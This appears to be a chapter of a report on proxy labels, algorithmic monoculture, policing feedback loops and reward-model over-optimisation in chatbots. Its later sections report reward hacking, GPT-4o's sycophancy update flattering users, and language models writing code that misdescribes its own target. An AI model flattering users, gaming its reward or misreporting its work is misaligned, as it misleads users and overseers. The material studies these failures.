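Developers often respond to unequal results by collecting more data on the group with worse results, which can work when the label is right. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, probably because their training data included too few recordings of Black speakers.

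Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the effects of missing data and wrong labels. They altered the training and validation records in seven datasets popular in fairness research and left the test records unchanged. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative. They then measured the gap between the groups in the share of actual positives that the model found.

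The table gives this gap in percentage points for five of their eight comparisons. The last column shows how well the inputs predict a person's group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction and groups compared | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Inputs reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
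| Disease on a chest X-ray, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumour, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Employment, White and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| No reoffending, White and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

Removing the group entirely did statistically significant harm in only two of the eight comparisons, the income and X-ray models for women. Wrong labels generally did more damage. In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as leaving out all the women. The damage was greatest where the inputs clearly revealed the group, as the offset formula predicts.

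The researchers also tested whether a group with slightly wrong labels was worth including. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, including it narrowed the gap in two of the eight comparisons and widened it in the other six, by 1 to 13 points. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding a disadvantaged group without checking its labels can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is thin, because most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In the clearest case, a comparison of married and unmarried people, including the unmarried group seemed to widen the gap even before any labels were flipped. There is better evidence that more data often failed to help.

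The test labels counted as correct only because nobody had deliberately altered them. For reoffending, they came from COMPAS data, which records whether someone was arrested again. The flipped labels were also chosen at random from each group's positives, whereas real errors tend to depend on things like how often someone sees a doctor.

Ceccon and colleagues could see the damage in their experiments because they had kept the original labels for testing. An organisation whose training and test data contain the same error would probably miss the damage. The researchers therefore recommend that organisations with only a little carefully labelled data on a disadvantaged group use it to test the model instead of adding it to the training set.

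## How the harm grows with deployment

A skewed score can lose a group a few places at one hospital and thousands across a country. The harm grows partly because a model that ranks a hundred times as many people makes about a hundred times as many mistakes. Wider deployment could also make each mistake worse, for instance if the same model excludes a person from every institution, or if its decisions distort the data used to train the next model.

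### More people at the same error rate

In the earlier example of a programme with places for 3% of people, the skewed proxy gave group B 6.9% of the places, although its members' needs justified 20%. If the programme ranks 10,000 people for 300 places, B gets about 21 places instead of 60, a loss of about 39.

The number of places that go to B would vary a little by luck even with a fair proxy. If each of the 300 places has a 20% chance of going to a member of B, the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 7 places.

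| People ranked | Places | Places B loses to the skewed proxy | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 39 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3,930 | 69 |

The total loss from the bias grows in proportion to the number of people ranked, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. The bias is therefore impossible to tell from luck in an office that ranks 100 people, but unmistakable across a million.

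A member of B has about a 1% chance of a place at every programme size in the table, compared with 3% under a fair proxy, so growth does not worsen any individual's chances. If a hundred separate offices with the same skew each ranked 10,000 people, B would lose 3,930 places in total, the same number as under one large programme. The total therefore depends on whether different decision-makers' errors disadvantage the same group.

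Suppose a population has five equal groups, and each of five offices understates a different group's need by 0.5. Each group gets 6.9% of the places at one office and 23.3% at each of the other four, which averages 20%. Every office still passes over some of the neediest people, but no group loses overall. If all five offices buy the same model, one group gets 6.9% of the places at all five.

Human prejudice usually varies from one decision-maker to another. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites research on American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere.

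### One score in many institutions

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants get three rejections. If all three employers use the same model, 50% do, so the ratio is 4.

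The researchers tested whether sharing training data raises this ratio. They trained models to predict several facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. In some runs, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in others each model had its own sample from the same source. Sharing the records generally made the models' errors fall on the same people more often, although average accuracy barely changed. The results were mixed for sharing a foundation model, which is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch had more overlapping errors than models built on a shared foundation model.

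The errors overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. This suggests that comparing groups can miss a person whom every model gets wrong. The result is weaker evidence that sharing components concentrates harm on a particular race.

An irrelevant hiring rule does more harm as more employers use it, because the same people are rejected each time. Applicants rejected by one employer for using an unusual font still have a chance elsewhere, unless every other employer's software has learned the same rule. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer does not in itself wrong the applicant, but that exclusion from a large part of the job market is a serious moral problem, whether or not the excluded people share a race or sex.

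Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that employers who share a ranking still have to fill their jobs. When the first firm hires its favourite candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work however many algorithms employers use.

This is a good answer to the claim that sharing a model must exclude more people. It is less persuasive for loans if lenders fund anyone who scores above a fixed cutoff. It also doesn't settle who is excluded. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm ranked some group last, using a single algorithm would be more likely to exclude a whole group. They describe other cases in which using several algorithms is more likely to do so, and see no obvious reason to think either kind of case is more realistic.

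Using several models offers little protection when the fault is in the label. Health algorithms typically predicted cost, so a hospital that changed supplier could easily have bought a different model with much the same error.

Sharing a model also changes the effect of random errors. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

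In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking of them is either correct or exactly backwards. Each evaluator ranks them correctly 60% of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its evaluator |
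|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.50 | 5.44 |
| Firm uses its evaluator | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Each firm gains from the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and average 4.50, less than the 4.72 they would have averaged if both had kept their evaluators. Two independent rankings give an 84% chance that at least one is correct and a firm hires the best candidate. A shared ranking lowers that chance to 70% because both firms now have the same noise, which might otherwise have cancelled out between them.

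In this example, the trap exists only when the algorithm is right between about 69% and 74% of the time. A more accurate algorithm improves hiring even when both firms use it. Later theory is also fairly reassuring about the quality of hires. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can do much better by considering their rivals' choices than by all interviewing the top scorers.

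*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that supplies hiring assessments. Employers shared 42 of its models, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Applicants were more often assessed by several different pymetrics models, so similarity between models matters more in practice than reuse of the same model.

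### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers increasingly use language models to read applications, and choosing different models avoids a monoculture only if those models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

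The researchers then had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% does not measure unfair exclusion.

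In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. When firms shared a single model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured ones had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job under a shared model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Kim and colleagues' simulations support either the critics of monoculture or Hedden and Raghavan, depending on whether the outcome is an interview or a job.

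*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares hiring decisions by models from ten providers before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants for their skills and experience. It also raised the share of applicants whom every firm rejected, from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, though some of that variation may reflect differences in skills rather than bias.

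Asking several models and combining their answers helps less than one might expect:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the earlier formula for panels of judges, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15% of the variance of the error. With a correlation of 0.2, it would remove 53%.
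- On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed it because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

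These three tests have known right answers and do not involve selecting people. They show that changing or combining models is a weak safeguard against shared mistakes, but they can't show whether the models would all underrate the same group.

### Decisions that create the next labels

Harm can also grow over time at a single institution. In the Oakland simulation, a forecast sent police to certain streets, and the arrests they made there became data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows when such a loop runs out of control.

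"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" uses an urn of red and black balls to model a police officer who covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls therefore represents both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that the officer patrols A.

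If crime is equally common in the two areas, patrols should be split evenly, but they settle at a random split drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two Oakland areas with the most records, area A would get about 62% of the patrols, give or take a couple of points. The loop makes the original imbalance permanent because the officer never collects the evidence that would correct it, but it does not make the imbalance worse.

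If two areas' crime rates differ at all, even by as little as the 10% and 11% in Ensign and colleagues' example, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. The amount of crime discovered in an area depends on its crime rate multiplied by its share of the patrols, so a slight lead keeps compounding.

The loop can be very slow, though. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the average growth rates imply that the police would record about 14,000 crimes before the patrols reached even a 60–40 split. The loop speeds up if old records drop out, because each new crime then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the busier of the two Oakland areas was getting all the patrols, although estimated drug use justified only 56.7%.

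Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight on residents' reports, 1 − w the weight on police discoveries, and x the share of patrols that go to A. If λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the average numbers of balls added each day are

A: λ_A · [(1 − w)x + w]

B: λ_B · [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]

The patrols settle where A's share of the new balls equals x. For rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this gives:

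| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| All | 52%, the correct share |

Even a modest number of records that do not depend on patrols stops the runaway feedback in this calculation, though a small error remains. This assumes that people in both areas report crime at its true rate. If residents of one area distrust the police and seldom call them, their reports would introduce another error.

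Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the loop without changing the forecasting program. If police go to A 90% of the time, the department leaves 90% of the crimes they discover there out of the program's data, and only 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining counts are proportional to the true crime rates. When the researchers filtered the data in much the same way for PredPol, the commercial program in the Oakland study, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct split. The method corrects for how often police visited, but not for what they noticed or chose to record. A department that stops more people in A than in B for the same behaviour would still have a skewed label.

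Some loops correct themselves. In the earlier child-welfare example of decision dependency, the model ranked type A families too low because the agency's help had kept their recorded harm down to 24%. If the agency followed the ranking and screened in only 20% of those families, their recorded harm would rise to 52%. The next model would then rank them first, using data that was more accurate because more children had come to harm. A loop entrenches an error when attention makes the recorded outcome more common, as patrols do with arrests, and reverses it when attention makes the outcome less common, as effective help does with harm.

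### When a language model chooses the target

If many analysts ask the same few language models to build their predictive models, a mistake that the language models habitually make in setting up the problem could spread to institutions that share no data or supplier. The most direct evidence so far comes from Zhang and Coston, who tested whether 11 language models account for decision dependency.

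Each request described a decision and a dataset and asked for code to train a predictive model. Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the request with different amounts of guidance and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model judged whether the code would estimate the outcome that would occur without intervention, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its judgments. The researcher and the judging model agreed on 104 of the 105 responses from newer models in the main sample.

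The table shows how often the code was suitable under three of the seven versions. The six older models date from before September 2026, when the researchers added five newer ones.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the intervention affects outcomes, and how the predictions will be used | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
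| The same | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The target, the assumption and the method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The same | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The employment data came from a job-training experiment that is famous among researchers who study cause and effect. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on this data because their training data included research on the experiment. If so, the models may do worse on an unfamiliar problem at a real agency.

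The newer models also differed greatly from one another. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code for 24 of 30 child-welfare requests and Claude Fable 5.1 for 7. The other three newer models together did so for 3 of 90.

In 57% of their unguided child-welfare responses, the newer models explained the problem but ignored it in the code. This was less common in health care (40%) and employment (14%). In one employment response, the text warned that the predictions were not estimates of earnings without training, but the code fitted the model to everyone's earnings, whether or not they had received training. Many of the other mismatched responses included a similar warning, including 63 of the 86 in child welfare. The warning is useful to an analyst who reads it, but an analyst who only runs the code gets a model that predicts the wrong outcome.

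Some responses were misleading. One described its output as a ranking of children by their risk if the agency did not step in, but its code used data from cases where the agency did. Among older models given a plain description of the setting, 8.1% of responses either said the code estimated the right target when it did not, or misdescribed the code, compared with 0.15% for newer models.

Even the perfect scores in the table would not have prevented the health algorithm's failure, because the researchers supplied cost as the outcome in the health-care task and counted a response as correct if it estimated cost without the care programme. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy for need and leave the choice of proxy to future work. Their study does not measure how often a language model would object to predicting cost. Human analysts may not object either, since nearly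 all of those in the Anthropic study mentioned earlier chose the outcome measure their AI agent favoured.

### One model to fix, or thousands of officials

Wider deployment multiplies the harm but also makes it easier to find, because the skew in a large programme stands out from chance variation. In defence of shared algorithms, Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes follow from one ranking rather than many.

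In an experiment, changing one label in the health algorithm removed most of the measured bias, which was far easier than retraining thousands of doctors would have been. But finding the fault took outside researchers with unusual access to the data. A central model is easier to correct only if someone can test it against the target and the model's owner acts on the result.

Human review is another possible safeguard, because different officials make different mistakes, which should spread the errors over more people. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, note that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and even with their own earlier decisions. But they doubt that this inconsistency is a good substitute for deliberate randomness, because social biases can still push bad outcomes towards the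 same groups.

Review also helps only the people whose cases reach a reviewer. The hospital in the cost study never referred patients below the 55th percentile to their doctors for the programme. Even among the patients it did refer, the doctors' choices were hardly better for Black patients than random selection.

Jain and colleagues propose a lottery weighted so that people with stronger claims have better chances. Following the philosopher John Broome, they argue that a person whose claim to a kidney is only slightly weaker than someone else's should still have some chance of getting it. They also argue that predictions are too uncertain for small differences in score to be decisive. To avoid giving a place to someone with a very weak claim, an institution can limit the lottery to people near the cutoff. If it has places for 25% of applicants, it might give half the places to the top 12.5%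 and fill the rest by lottery from the next 25%.

In the researchers' simulations, a lottery of this kind lowered the expected share of successful choices by about 2% and cut the number of people rejected by every institution by more than 20%, when there were more than two institutions. They also tested it on Swiss data from 2003, predicting who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter by score was right only about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered that accuracy by 0.8%.

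The lottery does much less for a group that the score underrates. Suppose the programme with places for 3% gives half its places to the top 1.5% by the skewed proxy and draws the rest at random from the next 3%. B's share rises from 6.9% to only about 7.1%, because its members still need 0.5 more than other people to enter the draw. A wider lottery would help B more, but would also give more places to people with little need. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgement on the facts and the number of acquittals is not limited.

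## Feeds and language models trained on clicks and ratings

A risk score ranks an existing group of people. Social media companies and chatbot developers rely on proxies more heavily. They predict what users will click on or rate highly, then search for the posts or answers with the highest predictions. This search tends to select whatever the proxy overrates, so even when a proxy is right on average, the selected posts or answers can do poorly on the target.

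A chatbot's developer typically asks people to compare pairs of answers. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, on these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The target is an answer that is good for the user, and the proxy is the reward model's score.

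### Why more optimisation widens the gap

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" here means the number that people try to raise, in other words the proxy.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

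- Regressional: choosing the highest values of the proxy also means choosing the luckiest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the target over the usual range but not at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the target, as when a teacher changes students' grades.
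- Adversarial: people with other goals exploit the proxy. In a story from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Random noise alone can cause the regressional kind. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers follows a normal curve with a variance of 1, and the reward model's scores add independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

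| Answers generated | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

The noise averages zero across all answers, but it is positive on average among the highest-scoring ones, so their scores overstate their quality. The overstatement grows as the developer searches harder. True quality still rises, though by less than the scores suggest, so the developer is not worse off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak when errors follow a normal curve. If the errors have a much longer tail than the target does, the highest scores come mostly from unusually large errors, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value.

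*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a chatbot with three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The chatbot initially gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a score for something irrelevant. If that score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k · reward), where k is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the total to 1.

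| k | How often the chatbot gives the worst answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, but strong optimisation moves it to the third. The reward model seriously overrated only this third answer, which made up 2% of the original output, so the model would have scored well in a test on typical answers.

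### Over-optimised reward models, 2022 to 2026

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human raters and counted its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. When they generated many answers and kept the best, the true score followed

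R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, α is the initial gain and β is the cost of over-optimisation. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores.

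Normally distributed noise alone would not have made the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length even after it stopped improving the answers.

Developers have still not eliminated the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation across several training methods. It reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model kept producing them until training collapsed.

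In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal model raised its proxy reward but cut its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test examples. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1.

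A fall is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimisation does no harm if the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, like the dating profiles that all added 3 cm. The paper also cites work describing other patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the kinds of answer that optimisation favours.

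This resembles the earlier distinction between differential and non-differential error, but here the error differs between kinds of output, not groups of people. Everyone who asked the legal model a question would have got the jargon. Such an error becomes linked to group membership only if some groups get more of the overrated outputs, or if those outputs harm them more.

### What people click on and what they want to see

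A feed typically ranks posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, retweeting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this ranking served users.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations.

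| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

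Engagement was a slightly useful proxy overall, since people liked the algorithm's choices a little more than the recent tweets. It failed for politics, where the algorithm chose tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that checked only usage would have missed this failure.

The researchers then re-ranked each reader's roughly twenty tweets by whether the reader wanted to see more like them. The top ten tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents barely changed.

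The audit is good evidence of what the algorithm selected at the time, but weaker evidence of lasting effects. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party.

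The algorithm had mostly similar effects on users on the left and the right. It amplified partisan and hostile tweets for both groups and made both feel worse about their opponents. The results don't suggest that engagement understates one group's preferences much more than another's.

Ranking by engagement could favour authors from larger groups even if it makes the same error for every reader. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook which found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by what they said they wanted showed them fewer. Suppose 80% of readers belong to one group, and engagement overstates every reader's interest in their own group's posts by the same amount. Authors in the larger group then get a boost from 80% of readers, while authors in the smaller group get one from only 20%. This is an inference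 from the Facebook result, and the Twitter audit did not measure authors' reach by group.

### How pooled ratings outvote a minority

A group-linked error arises more directly when a developer combines ratings from people who want different things. Most reward models assume that each answer a has a single value u(a), and that a rater prefers a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training finds the values that best fit everyone's choices, without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters disagree, these values rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

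Their example is a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to college. The Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, is vital to a few of the chatbot's users and irrelevant to most. In the following version, with invented numbers, 80% of raters come from richer families and 20% from poorer ones. Every rater prefers the answer that is worth more to them.

| Answer covers | Value to richer raters | Value to poorer raters | Average value | Comparisons won |
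|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scholarships | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Student loans | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 50% |
| The Pell Grant | 3 | 20 | 6.4 | 20% |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average value but comes last in the ratings. It would still come last if it were worth 200 to poorer raters, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. It has the highest average value once poorer raters make up more than about 9% of all raters, but the reward model ranks it first only when they are a majority.

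Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people would not help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. The two rankings agree if raters differ only by independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, which is another case of random error cancelling out.

Ranking by average value could let a few people with extreme wishes outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to them could be dangerous. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another option, which is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters and choose the answer whose lowest score from any group is highest. In the example, that is the Pell Grant answer, whose lowest value is 3, compared with 1 for loans and 0 for scholarships.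 According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied such pluralistic methods to widely available models.

Pooling can also cause trouble when the conflict is between raters' instructions rather than between groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on all the ratings preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings. They reduced the 25% to 13% by predicting a range of values for each answer and ranking answers by the low end.

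### Whose preferences reward models fit worst

The Pell Grant example shows how a minority can lose, but not which groups real reward models serve badly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to 493 opinion-survey questions. Elle then converted the scores into proportions and measured how closely they matched the share of people choosing each answer in 60 demographic groups.

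How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The models matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well than people with incomes below $30,000. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

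One would not predict this from the Pell Grant example, in which poorer people lose. But the two aren't directly comparable, because agreeing with a group's opinions is different from giving its members useful answers. The method may also favour some groups, because a reward model that scores every option similarly will look closest to the most evenly divided group, whatever that group thinks. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

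*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used software to translate 1,843 prompts into the dialect, along with a better and a worse answer to each. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

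This looks more like the pulse oximeter's flaw than a wrong target, since the models predicted the same preferences less accurately for one group. An offset would mean that the models score a text lower just because it is in the dialect. On the software's translations, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. But on pairs of texts written by people, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. The models may have scored the translations lower partly because they were unnatural, so the evidence for an offset is weak.

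### The sycophancy update of April 2025

The best-known product failure from training on ratings was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

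The checks before release failed in much the same way as tests of a risk score against its own label. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. The results were good, as expected, because training had rewarded similar signals. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released the update.

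The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's account shows a drift from the target across users in general and gives no figures by group. The harm may still have been unequal because, as with the hospital mobility score, the same error can matter much more to some people than to others. Flattery does little harm to someone who asks for help with an email, but OpenAI mentions risks to mental health and from emotional over-reliance.

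### Where the comparison with risk scores breaks down

Training a chatbot changes the answers that its reward model has to judge, whereas using a risk score doesn't change the people it ranks at the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent", because optimisation determines which unfamiliar answers the reward model must score. Testing the reward model's accuracy on the original answers therefore gives little information about its errors on later ones.

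This makes some of the errors easier to fix. A developer can pause training, ask people to rate the new answers and train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds raises the final true score in proportion to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. New ratings can correct a reward model that mistakenly rewards apologies, provided the raters dislike them, but can't correct the raters' own liking for flattery. Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out that second problem because it treats the ratings as the truth.

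Strong optimisation can also do more damage than a skewed ranking. Ranking by the skewed proxy in the earlier example still selected people with well above average need. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two railway switches and assigns the same values as people do to three of the four settings. It gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so a powerful optimiser would choose the collision. The paper proves that in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong value is enough to allow the worst result. The proof shows that such proxies can exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. As a precaution, the paper suggests limiting optimisation, for instance by choosing at random from the top few per cent of options.

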